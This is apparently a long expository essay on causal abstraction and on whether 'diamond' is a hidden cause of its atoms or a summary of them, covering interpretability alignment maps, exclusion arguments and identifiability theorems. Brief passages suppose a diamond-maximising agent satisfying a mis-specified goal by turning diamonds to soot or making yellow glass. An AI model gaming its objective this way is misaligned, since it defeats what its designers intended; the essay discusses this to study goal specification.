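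The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of all days are busy because of tourists, who also leave £20 in tips. Tourists are now a real common cause of sales and revenue. The owner observes revenue of £60 on days with 20 items sold and £20 on days with 10. If the staff sell 20 items every day in the usual mixture, average revenue is £40 plus £10 in tips. This total of £50 differs from the observed £60, which reveals the confounding. But if they reach 20 items with 5 teas and 15 cakes, the average is £60, and if they reach 10 items with 10 teas, it is £20. Both averages match the observations, so there seems to be no confounding.

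Zhu and colleagues conclude that causal claims about aggregated variables usually make sense only with reference to the microstates. They recommend natural macro-interventions, which keep the usual mixture of microstates, as projected abstractions do. These interventions preserve the absence of confounding even when nobody knows the full low-level model, but they give the wrong answer to an owner who wants to know what happens if she promotes cake.

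### Matching any algorithm to a neural network

If a modeller can use any map at all, almost nothing about the system limits her choice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show this for neural networks, which process an input through a series of layers, each a list of numbers. Researchers who want to know whether a network follows a certain algorithm look for an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's numbers as new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. The test has three steps:

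1. Run the network on one input and record the coordinates that stand for a variable.
2. Run it on another input, but swap in the recorded coordinates and convert the result back into the layer's own numbers.
3. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

The proportion of swaps with the right output is the interchange intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map passes every test of this kind under five assumptions:

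- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms with the same outputs as the network. For example, the theorem implies that a network that adds numbers implements every method of addition that fits into its layers. Roughly, this is because every layer still contains enough information to identify the input. A complicated enough map can use that information to compute the algorithm's variables, and can send each swapped combination to a state with the right output.

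The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy for two of the proposed algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the relevant information. With flexible nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even for a network with random, untrained weights, these maps reached more than 80 per cent accuracy.

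In another task, language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Only the two largest learned to do this, yet nonlinear maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and it does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The experiments partly fill this gap, because the researchers measured accuracy on examples held out of training. But for one algorithm, which copies the first item before doing anything else, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every type of map. The team thinks their maps were not flexible enough.

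If a designer uses unrestricted maps to look for the concept of diamond in an agent's world model, a successful match may reflect the flexibility of the map rather than anything the agent represents.

### Limits on maps and a preference for simplicity

One reply is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Linear maps came close to a perfect match on the mango task only in the fully trained model, so this restriction separates a network that has learned the task from one that has not. But researchers have found evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which linear maps could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They note that an older debate about probes, which are small models that read information out of a network, never settled the same question. Geiger and colleagues suggest connecting the choice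 of maps to generalisation and prediction. This seems right, because a map that fits only the cases it was trained on is no use for new ones.

Another possible restriction is to start from what people can do. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, point out that the usual approach is circular. To decide whether an action is an intervention on X, a researcher has to know whether it affects other variables only through X, and that already requires a causal model. They avoid this circularity by defining causality in terms of elementary actions, but agents with different tools have different elementary actions. For example, a jeweller can replace a stone, and a chemist might be able to break a single bond.

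Simplicity is a stronger rival to purpose as a criterion for choosing an abstraction. Independent positions are simpler than correlated mixtures, and densities with local links are simpler than particles that might all collide. Like simplicity, two other criteria make no reference to anyone's goals. *Natural Latents* favours variables that can be inferred from any part of the system. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) uses independent components of the data to detect badly defined variables, an approach similar to independent component analysis.

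However, simplicity does not always single out one set of variables. In linear systems with normally distributed variables, infinitely many sets satisfy the version of the causal Markov condition that Spirtes uses. Simplicity must also be weighed against detail. D is simpler than T because it has two values instead of three, but T also predicts conduction. The extra value is worth including if someone needs to know about conduction. Simplicity can therefore eliminate most of the millions of summaries that would work for the toy atom, but the choice among the rest still depends partly on purpose.

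### What three trades would count as diamond

Arbital's four-neighbour rule gives a definite answer for every atom, but people with different purposes would often want a different answer. There are at least three borderline cases.

In hexagonal diamond, also known as lonsdaleite, every interior atom bonds to four other carbon atoms and so satisfies the rule, as in ordinary diamond. Only the stacking of the layers is different. Tetrahedral amorphous carbon, a hard material used mainly for thin coatings, has no regular crystal structure. Most of its atoms, often 80 per cent or more, have four carbon neighbours and satisfy the rule, while most of the others have three and do not.

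Atoms on the surface of a gem fail because they have fewer carbon neighbours and often bond to hydrogen or oxygen instead. This affects only about one atom in several million in a one-carat stone, but roughly one in ten in a grain of diamond powder five nanometres across.

The table shows what a jeweller, a physicist who studies the crystal, and a toolmaker might reasonably count.

| | Four-neighbour rule | Jeweller | Physicist | Toolmaker |
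|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal diamond | Interior atoms count | No, because it does not come as gems | A separate crystal structure | Yes, if it is hard enough |
| Tetrahedral amorphous carbon | Most atoms count | No | No, because it has no crystal lattice | Yes, as a hard coating |
| Surface atoms of a gem | Do not count | Yes, as part of the stone's weight | Part of the crystal, but with different properties | Yes, because the surface does the cutting |

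Other distinctions don't follow the four-neighbour rule at all. A jeweller may charge much more for a mined diamond than for one from a laboratory because of the stones' different histories, although the atoms in both have four neighbours. A toolmaker who cuts steel may prefer cubic boron nitride, which contains no carbon, because diamond reacts with hot iron. None of these people is mistaken about the microstates.

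"Diamond" seems to have an exact definition because somebody has already chosen one. Arbital's puzzle needs only some exact rule, but the choice of rule would affect what the diamond maximiser made. Under Arbital's rule, the agent would have no reason to prefer ordinary diamond to hexagonal diamond, and with a fixed supply of carbon it would make one large crystal rather than a heap of powder.

### Pointing to a sample

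In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered a way to keep purposes like these out of the meaning of a word. They argued that terms for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "water", get their reference from samples. People point to some stuff and use the word for whatever has the same underlying nature, even if they don't yet know what that nature is. On this account, "diamond" referred to a form of carbon long before chemists discovered that diamond is carbon, and a glass fake was never a diamond, even if it fooled every jeweller.

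This account persuasively explains how people can be wrong about what they are talking about, and it also excludes neopentane. It works best when the samples share one underlying nature. Jade is the hard case, because people use the word for two different minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium and magnesium) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium). They look similar, and both are tough enough for fine carving. Putnam accepted that "jade" applies to both.

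The history of jade makes the problem worse. Chinese craftsmen carved nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. If the original samples had fixed what "jade" refers to, jadeite would have been fake jade. A defender of Kripke and Putnam can answer that the new stones became samples too. But people accepted them because of how they looked and what carvers could do with them, so purpose helped determine what the word refers to.

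The samples of diamond are less mixed, but they still belong to several kinds at once. Every stone in a jeweller's tray is made of carbon, almost all of its atoms have four carbon neighbours, and those atoms form a cubic lattice. "The same stuff as this" could therefore include both graphite and hexagonal diamond, only hexagonal diamond, or neither. All three readings exclude the glass fake and refer to microstructure, so pointing to the tray does not settle which one a speaker means.

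## Whether a concept causes its parts or is made of them

Someone who points to a tray of stones and says "the same stuff as this" might think of diamond as something that makes the atoms bond as they do, as the latent-factor view suggests, or as the way the atoms are bonded, as the abstraction view suggests. Observation alone cannot show which is right, but an experiment on a single bond can.

### Cutting one bond

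Suppose that the toy carbon atom is diamond half the time. There are two ways to model this:

- In the latent-factor model, a fair coin determines D. If D = 1, all four bonds form. If D = 0, the atom gets one of the other fifteen microstates, each with equal probability.
- In the abstraction model, the conditions in which the atom formed determine its bonds. They produce the all-bonded microstate with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/30. D is then the product B₁ × B₂ × B₃ × B₄.

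Every combination of D and the four bonds has the same probability in both models, so even a chemist who could observe D directly could not tell the models apart. Bond 1 is present with probability 11/15 (about 0.73), which rises to 9/11 (about 0.82) if bond 2 is present. Correlations like this often have a common cause, but they do not favour the latent factor here because both models include one. In the latent-factor model the common cause is D, and in the abstraction model it is the heat and pressure in which the atom formed.

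Now somebody cuts bond 1, which is the intervention do(B₁ = 0). In the latent-factor model, D is upstream of the bonds, so the cut does not affect it. D is still 1 half the time, and in those cases the model describes a diamond atom with only three bonds. In the abstraction model, D is always 0, because it is a product that includes B₁. If the chemist had only observed that bond 1 was missing, without anyone cutting it, she would have concluded from either model that D = 0.

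The abstraction model matches what people mean by "diamond". Under Arbital's rule, a carbon atom with three carbon neighbours is not diamond, and a chemist who said an atom was still diamond after losing a bond would have misunderstood the word. In the latent-factor model, D is closer to "this atom formed in diamond-making conditions", which stays true even if the atom's bonds are later cut. A diamond maximiser with this D as its goal could therefore turn its finished diamonds into soot and still meet the goal equally well.

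Reversing the arrow, so that the bonds cause D, gives the right answer when somebody cuts a bond but the wrong one when somebody sets D, because intervening on a variable does not change its causes. After do(D = 1), the atom would be diamond regardless of its bonds, and half the time at least one bond would be missing.

| Relation between D and the bonds | Chance that D = 1 after do(B₁ = 0) | Chance of four bonds after do(D = 1) |
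|---|---|---|
| D causes the bonds | 1/2 | 1 |
| The bonds cause D | 0 | 1/2 |
| D is made of the bonds | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row is right in both columns. Turning an atom into diamond means giving it four bonds, and if one of those bonds is removed, it is no longer diamond. A causal arrow in either direction gives the wrong result for one of these changes.

A diamond's dependence on its bonds shows only when enough of them change, as when somebody heats the stone without oxygen until it becomes graphite. The stone is still diamond after losing one of its roughly 2 × 10²² bonds, so it may seem to be a counterexample. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) discusses an example that raises the same difficulty. Both kidneys are part of the system that regulates the concentration of the blood, but removing one has no effect because the other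 compensates.

### Constitution

Philosophers use the term "constitution" for the relation between a whole and the parts that make it up. As Baumgartner and Casini describe the usual contrast with causation, an effect depends on its cause but not the reverse, and the two do not overlap in space and time, whereas a whole and its parts overlap and depend on each other.

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver turned this mutual dependence into an experimental test. Roughly, a part is a constituent of a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. The bonds of the toy atom seem to pass. But Craver also required the interventions to be surgical, so that an intervention on the whole could affect a part only through the whole. Nobody can intervene on D like this, because the only way to turn an atom into diamond is to form its missing bonds. Philosophers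 use the term "fat-handed" for an intervention that directly changes several things at once. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses this idea to explain relations between levels without treating them as causal.

Craver and colleagues proposed a different theory in 2021. They describe a phenomenon by its input and output, and count something as a constituent if it is causally between the two. For diamond, the input might be dragging a stone across glass and the output a scratch, with the bonds in between. Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes constitution a kind of causation. The objection seems right for diamond, because the theory can explain how bonds help to produce a scratch but not how they make up diamond.

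### Atoms and diamond in one causal graph

A modeller might still want a single causal graph that contains D, the four bonds and the response "scratches", which holds only when D = 1. Only 16 of the 32 combinations of values for D and the bonds are possible. Nobody can change D while holding all four bonds fixed, or change a bond while holding D at 1. The usual test for a direct cause, varying one variable while holding the others fixed, therefore can't separate the effects of D from those of the bonds.

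Learning the graph from observations fails as well. Many methods remove the link between two variables if they are independent given some of the others. For instance, if a drug helps patients only by lowering their blood pressure, then the drug and recovery are independent given blood pressure, and the method correctly removes the direct link between them. In the toy model, this rule removes too much:

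- Given all four bonds, D has only one possible value, so it provides no further information about scratching. The rule removes the link between D and scratching.
- Given D, the bonds provide no further information about scratching, because the response depends only on D. The rule removes the links between the bonds and scratching.

Scratching ends up with no causes in the graph, even though D predicts it perfectly. More data would not help. The rule assumes that independence means there is no causal link, but D is independent of scratching given the bonds only because the bonds determine D.

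### Baumgartner's argument against high-level causes

If the bonds are enough to produce a scratch, it is unclear what being diamond adds. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this kind of argument about minds and brains, known as the exclusion argument. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, derives a version of it from Woodward's own theory of causation.

In the 2003 statement of that theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything off the causal path from X to Y stays fixed. The intervention must also be independent of any cause of Y that does not act through X, since otherwise that cause might be responsible for the change. Applied to diamond, Baumgartner's argument runs as follows:

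1. D is not identical to the bonds, but it cannot change unless at least one bond changes.
2. The relation between D and the bonds is not causal.
3. The bonds cause the scratch. Because they do not cause D, they must do this by a path that does not include D.
4. An intervention on D must therefore be independent of the bonds.
5. No change in D can be independent of the bonds, because of step 1.
6. Nobody can intervene on D in the required sense, so D does not cause the scratch.

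Leaving the bonds out of the model does not help, because the definition of an intervention covers every cause of the scratch, including those the model omits.

Baumgartner thinks the argument is valid but its conclusion is false. He holds that whether high-level variables have low-level effects is a question for scientists, not for philosophers working from definitions. So either Woodward's definition or the claim that high-level variables are distinct from low-level ones must be wrong. Denying that they are distinct is more plausible for the toy atom, where only one microstate has D = 1, than for a diamond stone. A vast number of atomic arrangements count as a diamond stone, so being diamond can't be identical to any one of them.

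The argument applies to far more than minds and diamonds. *The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard, 2023) considers a gun fired at close range. Whether the gun fires depends on the states of its particles taken together, and those particles affect the victim's body. Nobody can fire the gun without changing some of the particles, so by Baumgartner's reasoning the firing does not cause the victim's death. The same reasoning would rule out bonds as causes, because they depend on electrons and nuclei.

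Some philosophers formulate the exclusion argument using causal Bayes nets, which are causal graphs combined with probabilities. Gebharter shows that this version does not need two of the usual premises: that physical events have complete physical causes, and that effects do not systematically have more than one sufficient cause. In the toy model, these premises seem unnecessary because D can't add information about anything once the bonds are known. But the same reasoning would also exclude the bonds as causes of the scratch, because they add no information about scratching once D is known.

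One proposed solution is to weaken the dependence between the levels. Gebharter (2024) considers a version in which mental states depend only probabilistically on physical ones. This might be plausible for minds, but it does not help with diamond, because Arbital's rule makes D an exact function of the bonds.

### Woodward's reply

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. According to *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022), an intervention on a high-level variable changes the low-level state at the same time, and the low-level state is not a confounder. In a drug trial, researchers control for diet because patients who take the drug might also eat differently, but they do not try to give patients the drug while holding its molecules fixed. The bonds are like the drug's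 molecules.

This reply needs a way to tell which variables can cause one another. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, proposes a condition called independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if interventions could set each variable to any of its values in combination with any values of the others. A combination counts as possible here even if the laws of nature might exclude it, but not if logic, mathematics or the meanings of words exclude it.

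D and the bonds fail this test, because an atom can't be diamond while bond 1 is missing. Neither is a cause of the other. D and a scratch on a piece of glass pass it. The atom may be diamond but never touch the glass, or it may not be diamond and something else may scratch the glass. D can therefore cause the scratch, provided that every way of setting D has the same effect on it. (This rules out ambiguous interventions such as raising total cholesterol.)

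A common objection to causation from higher to lower levels is that a whole cannot cause its own parts. Woodward agrees that, for example, the motion of a body of water does not cause the simultaneous motion of one of its molecules. But he argues that a variable describing a whole can affect a variable describing one of its parts. His main example is a nerve cell. The voltage across its membrane affects how easily ions pass through channels in the membrane, and the flow of ions in turn affects the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels did. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage fixed. The two variables can therefore be fixed independently, even though the channels are part of the membrane.

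A jeweller who squeezes a diamond can break a bond inside it. The force on the stone can be set independently of the state of that bond, so the force can cause the break. But the stone's being diamond does not cause the bonds that make it diamond.

Blanchard argues that Woodward's approach is now too permissive. If an intervention on a whole may change its parts, the whole can count as the cause of an effect that only one part produces. Suppose that a gas attaches to the toy atom only where bond 1 is missing. Making the atom diamond always prevents this, so D might seem to be the cause even though only bond 1 matters. Woodward's requirement that every way of setting D have the same effect rules out D in this case, because seven of the fifteen microstates with D = 0 still have bond 1 and the other eight do not. But if the four bonds could only form and break together, no experiment could separate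 the effect of D from that of bond 1. Blanchard considers two other attempts to repair the theory and concludes that the problem is still open.

Even so, Woodward's position is stronger. Baumgartner's conclusion follows from the 2003 definition, but that definition requires an experiment that the meaning of "diamond" makes impossible. The impossibility shows that the definition does not suit variables at different levels, and it is no reason to doubt that diamonds scratch glass.

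Independent fixability is also limited, because Woodward takes the relevant notion of possibility for granted. To know that D = 1 and B₁ = 0 are incompatible, a modeller must already accept that D is the product of the bonds. Someone who insisted that D was a hidden cause would say the combination was possible, and the condition could not prove her wrong. The broken bond provides the reason to reject her model, which is that people don't use the word "diamond" for a variable that behaves like hers.

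Causal abstraction avoids some of these problems by putting D and the bonds in separate models rather than in one graph. In the constructive abstractions that Geiger and colleagues describe, an intervention on D is the translation of an intervention on the bonds. Nobody has to change D while holding the bonds fixed, so Baumgartner's fourth step has no counterpart.

### Seed crystals

Someone who favours the latent-factor view can reply that existing diamond does cause new bonds to form between atoms. Manufacturers grow synthetic diamond by placing a thin slice of diamond in a hot gas that contains carbon. Carbon atoms settle on the slice and bond in the same pattern. On other materials, the same process often produces a mass of tiny crystals instead.

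Let D₀ be 1 when the seed is diamond, which it is half the time, and 0 otherwise. Let B₁ to B₄ be the bonds of an atom in the new layer. Assume that the atom gets all four bonds when the seed is diamond and one of the other fifteen microstates when it is not. Cutting bond 1 still leaves D₀ equal to 1 half the time. This is correct because damage to the new layer does not change the seed, but it was the wrong answer when D described the atom itself. D₀ and the new bonds are also independently fixable.

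Woodward accepts causes of this kind. When somebody stirs a fluid, for example, large eddies pass energy to smaller ones, until the smallest lose it as heat. This takes time, so the large eddies are not simply made of the small ones they produce. The influence can also run in both directions, as it does between a monkey's rank in its troop and its serotonin level. Researchers can study each direction separately by moving the monkey to a troop of smaller animals, which changes its rank first, or by giving it a drug, which changes its serotonin first. In a growing crystal, each new layer likewise becomes the surface on which the next one forms.

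The reply succeeds, but it does not show that diamond causes its own bonds. The new atom's diamondhood is still the product of its four current bonds. D₀ may also be too coarse to predict the new layer in detail, because faults in a seed's crystal structure often continue into the diamond that grows on it.

### The picture and the atoms

The latent-factor view has a better answer, which is that diamond is latent relative to a picture and an abstraction relative to the atoms. The formulas x = g(z) and z = τ(x) look like rivals, but they use x for different things. If a is the arrangement of the atoms, x is a photograph and l covers the lamp, the camera and so on, both views can be right:

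D = τ(a) and x = g(D, l).

This has sensible implications for interventions. Turning the stone into graphite changes D and the photograph, while retouching the photograph changes neither D nor the atoms. It also fits how researchers use latent factors for images, because they want to explain the pixels and don't need to claim that the concept produces the atoms. In some statistical models, latents are similarly functions of some measurements and causes of others.

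The difficulty is that light interacts with the atoms, not with a variable called D. Let h be the physical process that produces the photograph from the atoms and the lighting. The two formulas fit together only if

h(a, l) = g(τ(a), l) for every a and l.

The photograph must therefore depend on the atoms only through D and the other factors the modeller chose. This is the abstract invariance condition again, with the photograph as the downstream effect.

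Real stones can violate this condition. Cracks scatter light, and foreign atoms or gaps in a crystal can absorb some colours. Suppose one stone contains ten boron atoms per million carbon atoms, and another contains ten isolated nitrogen atoms per million instead. Each foreign atom replaces a carbon neighbour of four carbon atoms, so in both stones about 40 carbon atoms per million fail Arbital's rule. The share that passes is 0.99996 in both, yet the boron stone is blue and the nitrogen stone is yellowish. A model with only the diamond share, the lamp and the camera cannot explain the difference.

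The obvious fix is to add factors for colour centres and cracks. This works if the list stays short, but its length depends on how much detail the camera records. A small photograph might need only a few extra numbers, while a microscope image might need the position of every crack. With a powerful enough instrument, the list would come close to describing the microstate.

The additional factors can also overlap with diamond. If a stone contains added boron, the share of its atoms that pass Arbital's rule cannot be exactly 1, so the share and the amount of boron cannot be set independently. A coarser variable, such as whether the stone has the crystal structure of diamond, is a better latent factor in this respect because a little boron does not change it.

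Another possible repair is to treat colour centres as noise, but this is risky if they are more common in diamonds than in other stones. Most mined diamonds contain nitrogen, and many have a faint yellow tint. If all the fakes in a set of training pictures were colourless, a learner might combine diamond and yellowness into one factor, and an agent that pursued this factor could score well by making yellow glass.

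The latent-factor view therefore correctly describes how diamond relates to photographs, scratches and later crystal growth, wherever the remaining atomic details make no difference or the model includes them separately, but not how diamond relates to its own bonds. The abstraction view is right about the bonds, but a variable can be a function of the atoms without being a good explanation of every picture of them. A designer who found a promising factor in an agent's world model would have to check both what happens to the factor when the bonds change and whether stones with the same value of the factor look the same in the same light.

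## What can be identified when variables exist at several levels

Suppose a designer finds a factor in an agent's world model that behaves like diamond. She would want to know whether a quite different factor would have fitted the same data. This is harder to settle than it is for a simple list of hidden factors, because diamond is a summary of bonds, and the bonds are a summary of what electrons do. Researchers use the word "identifiable" for three different questions about such a system:

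- Do the data determine the variables?
- Do the data determine the state map between a low-level model and a high-level one?
- Do the data and a coarse causal graph together determine the size of a causal effect?

### Variables, maps and effects

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A chemist who can see all four bonds of the toy atom knows the low-level variables, but she can't tell from the bonds whether to summarise them with T or N, since both predict which atoms scratch and which conduct.

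Even when both models are fixed, several maps between them may work. Imagine a house with two identical switches, each controlling its own lamp, and a high-level model with one switch and one lamp. The map could take the high-level values from either pair. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) scores a map by its worst error over a chosen set of interventions, and counts the map as consistent if that error is zero. Both maps for the house have zero error, so experiments on the switches would not distinguish them. A record of the high-level values alongside the state of the house would show which map is right, but such records are often missing. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* reviews earlier methods for learning maps, and these methods need information from both levels.

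For causal effects, Xia and Bareinboim use the classical definition. If Q is the answer to a causal question, a graph and a set of data identify it when

Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

for any two models M₁ and M₂ that have this graph and produce these data. The graph can be a cluster causal diagram, in which each node stands for a group of variables.

Suppose a workshop wants to know whether a diamond coating makes drills last longer. Two factories each supply half of the drills. In the coarse graph, the factory affects both the coating and the lifespan, and the coating affects the lifespan. The factory node can stand for dozens of variables, such as the type of steel and the temperature of the ovens, and nobody needs to know how these affect one another.

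| | Drills with a coating | Coated drills that last a year | Uncoated drills that last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Factory 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Overall, 82 per cent of coated drills last a year, compared with 38 per cent of uncoated ones. If the records show which factory made each drill, the workshop can compare coated and uncoated drills from the same factory. It would then find that 70 per cent of drills would last a year if all were coated and 50 per cent if none were, so the effect of coating is 20 percentage points. If the records omit the factory, they fit equally well with a model in which the factory makes no difference to lifespan and the coating adds 44 points. The workshop then can't work out the effect of the coating, even though it is clear what a diamond coating is.

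This problem is general. Xia and Bareinboim distinguish observations, the results of interventions, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In almost all models, inferring the results of interventions from observations, or counterfactuals from the results of interventions, requires further assumptions. A coarse graph can supply those assumptions, but it has to be correct about the coarse variables. In the insurance example, an analyst who left out the extra arrow from the company to the claim would wrongly predict that cheap plans from both companies succeed equally often.

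### Ordering models by how fine they are

Theorems about variables usually show that all models that fit the data are the same apart from harmless differences, as Brehmer and colleagues proved for pairs of pictures. Li and colleagues point out that this standard is too strict if interventions often change several factors together. They also note that one can always build a more complicated model with the same observable data, for example by adding dummy variables.

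They therefore ask what all the models that fit have in common. Write θ ⪯ θ′ if model θ is an abstraction of model θ′, which means that θ is at least as coarse. The true model θ* is identifiable up to the abstraction θ if

P_θ′ = P_θ* implies θ ⪯ θ′

for every model θ′ under consideration. Here P is the distribution of the pairs of pictures. Arithmetic offers a rough comparison. The numbers 12, 18 and 30 are all different, but each is a multiple of 6.

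For θ to count as an abstraction of θ′, three conditions must hold:

- Every factor in θ′ belongs to exactly one group, and each group corresponds to one factor in θ.
- Arrows between the factors in θ follow the arrows between members of different groups in θ′.
- Each factor in θ has the same distribution as a sum of functions of the group's members, z_j = Σ hᵢ(z′ᵢ).

If each of two models is an abstraction of the other, they are equivalent in the older sense, so the new definition extends the old one. The new definition is also easy to satisfy with a model that merges everything into a single factor, but such a model provides almost no information, so it matters how fine the shared model can be.

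### Which factors merge

The data are again pairs of pictures from before and after an unknown intervention, but the intervention can now target any of several sets of factors instead of one factor at a time.

The main theorem gives the finest groups that it guarantees in three steps:

1. For each set of factors that an intervention might hit, list the factors that stay the same. These are the ones that are neither targets nor downstream of a target.
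2. Put two factors in the same group if they appear in exactly the same lists.
3. Draw an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first directly causes any member of the second.

Li and colleagues prove that the resulting graph never contains a cycle. They illustrate the theorem with five numbered factors and three possible sets of targets, {3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. A more concrete example would be pictures of a kitchen in which a gas flame heats a pan of water, the water gives off steam, and a thermometer shows the water's temperature. Somebody can replace the water, adjust a fan that controls the amount of steam, or turn the flame up or down.

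| Factor | Target {3}: new water | Targets {3, 4}: new water and fan | Targets {4, 5}: fan and flame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colour of the tiles | Same | Same | Same |
| 2. Position of the table | Same | Same | Same |
| 3. Temperature of the water | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| 4. Amount of steam | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| 5. Size of the flame | Same | Same | Changes |

The lists of unchanged factors are {1, 2, 5} for the first two sets of targets and {1, 2} for the third. The tiles and the table appear in every list, so they merge into one group, {1, 2}. The water and the steam appear in none, so they merge into another, {3, 4}. The flame appears only in the first two lists, so it forms its own group, {5}. The resulting graph has an arrow from the flame to the combined variable for water and steam.

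The flame is a separate factor, even though nobody ever changed it on its own, because some interventions change the water and steam without changing the flame, and others change the flame without changing the tiles and table. If somebody could also adjust the fan alone, the steam would change while the water stayed the same, so the water and steam would become separate factors too. If nobody could change the flame, it would merge with the tiles and table.

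A few overlapping interventions can therefore go a long way. Suppose the toy atom's bonds have adjustable lengths that do not affect one another. One kind of intervention changes the lengths of bonds 1 and 2 together, and another changes bonds 2 and 3 together. Bond 1 stays the same only in the second case, bond 3 only in the first, bond 4 in both and bond 2 in neither. All four bonds are then in separate groups, although no intervention ever changed a single bond. (The example uses lengths because the theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no variables.)

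As in the proof by Brehmer and colleagues, the pairs lie on different surfaces, here with one surface for each list of unchanged factors. Any other model that produces the same data must therefore have matching lists. A learner can then combine the lists, for instance by taking the factors in one that are missing from another.

Like the earlier result, the theorem assumes a graph without cycles that accounts for every independence, continuous factors, smooth mechanisms, a smooth and invertible mixing function, and interventions that cut their targets off completely from their causes. Using coarser variables therefore does not solve the problem of a fake diamond that looks exactly like a real one.

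Under a further theorem, the learner can sometimes recover a single factor from inside a group. The learner collects all the pairs with the same list of unchanged factors and finds the targets that their interventions share. In the kitchen, interventions on {3} and {3, 4} both leave {1, 2, 5} unchanged, and they share only factor 3, the temperature of the water. Across these pairs, the new temperature never depends on anything in the first picture. The steam sometimes does, because when somebody changes only the water, the fan stays as it was. The learner can use this difference to isolate the temperature if it is a single real number. But the theorem does not establish how temperature and steam affect each other.

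These results assume unlimited data. Li and colleagues say that learning the model is a separate problem, and they demonstrate one possible method only on a small artificial example.

### Changing the coordinates inside a block

Block-identifiability means that a learner can recover a group of latent coordinates, such as {3, 4}, as a whole, while the coordinates inside the group stay undetermined. One network might store the temperature and the steam in that group, and another might store their sum and difference, so the meaning of each number may be unclear. Established methods with this kind of guarantee include additive decoders, which compute each block's contribution to the data separately and then add the contributions together.

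Zaghw and colleagues ask whether this leftover freedom matters for someone who wants to intervene on a concept. It does for individual coordinates. Suppose one network stores the toy atom as its four bonds, while another replaces the second number with M, which is 1 if bonds 1 and 2 differ and 0 if they match. Diamond is (1, 1, 1, 1) in the first network and (1, 0, 1, 1) in the second. Changing the first number to 0 cuts one bond in the first network but two in the second, because M is still 0, which means bonds 1 and 2 must match.

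Setting all four numbers in the block avoids this. Each microstate has exactly one code in each network, so an engineer can translate the code for the microstate she wants and set the block to the result. She also has to translate the rule for computing D, which now picks out (1, 0, 1, 1).

The main theorem makes this general. It concerns models without randomness, in which each high-level concept has its own block of low-level coordinates and interventions set complete blocks. An invertible change of description, T, preserves every constructive abstraction on these blocks if and only if

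T = σ ∘ D.

Here D (not the variable for diamond) applies a separate invertible change within each block, and σ then moves the coordinates to new positions. The permutation σ is compatible if every coordinate moves to a position that allows the same values. It can swap whole blocks or scatter one block's coordinates among another's, as long as the record of which coordinates belong to which concept is updated to match.

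A change T preserves an abstraction if each concept still depends on only one block and setting a block still means giving it fixed values. T does this if it has the form above, because a modeller can undo the permutation, undo the change inside the block and apply the old rule for the concept. To prove the converse, Zaghw and colleagues consider an abstraction that keeps every detail of every block. If T preserves even this abstraction, each old block must be a function of one new block, which forces T into that form.

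A counterexample with two yes-or-no variables shows what goes wrong when blocks mix. Let x₁ and x₂ record whether two atoms are diamond, and let each be its own block. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Define a new description by

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂).

The new number y₁ is 1 when exactly one atom is diamond, and y₂ is 1 when the second atom is diamond. The original values can still be recovered, since x₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂ and x₂ = y₂. But to make sure that the first atom is not diamond, an engineer has to set y₁ to 1 if the second atom is diamond and to 0 if it isn't. The intervention do(X₁ = 0) therefore sets y₁ to the value of y₂ rather than to a constant.

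Each concept also no longer has its own block, because the first atom's status depends on both numbers and the second atom's depends on one of them. The translated model still makes all the right predictions as long as we translate every intervention in the same way.

However, a change outside the class σ ∘ D does not break every abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues give an exception with four yes-or-no variables in two blocks, {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}. The two concepts are whether the members of each pair differ, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. The new description is

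T₊(x) = (x₁ ⊕ x₃, x₂ ⊕ x₃, x₃, x₄).

This mixes the blocks by flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1. Flipping both doesn't change whether they differ, so each concept still depends only on its own block, by the same formula as before.

The exception works better for reading the concepts than for setting them. Setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 translates into setting y₁ and y₂ to the current value of y₃. Whatever that value is, y₁ and y₂ match, so the first concept gets the right value, but the translated intervention doesn't set the block to fixed values. This looks like only a partial success by the stricter standard used elsewhere in the theorem.

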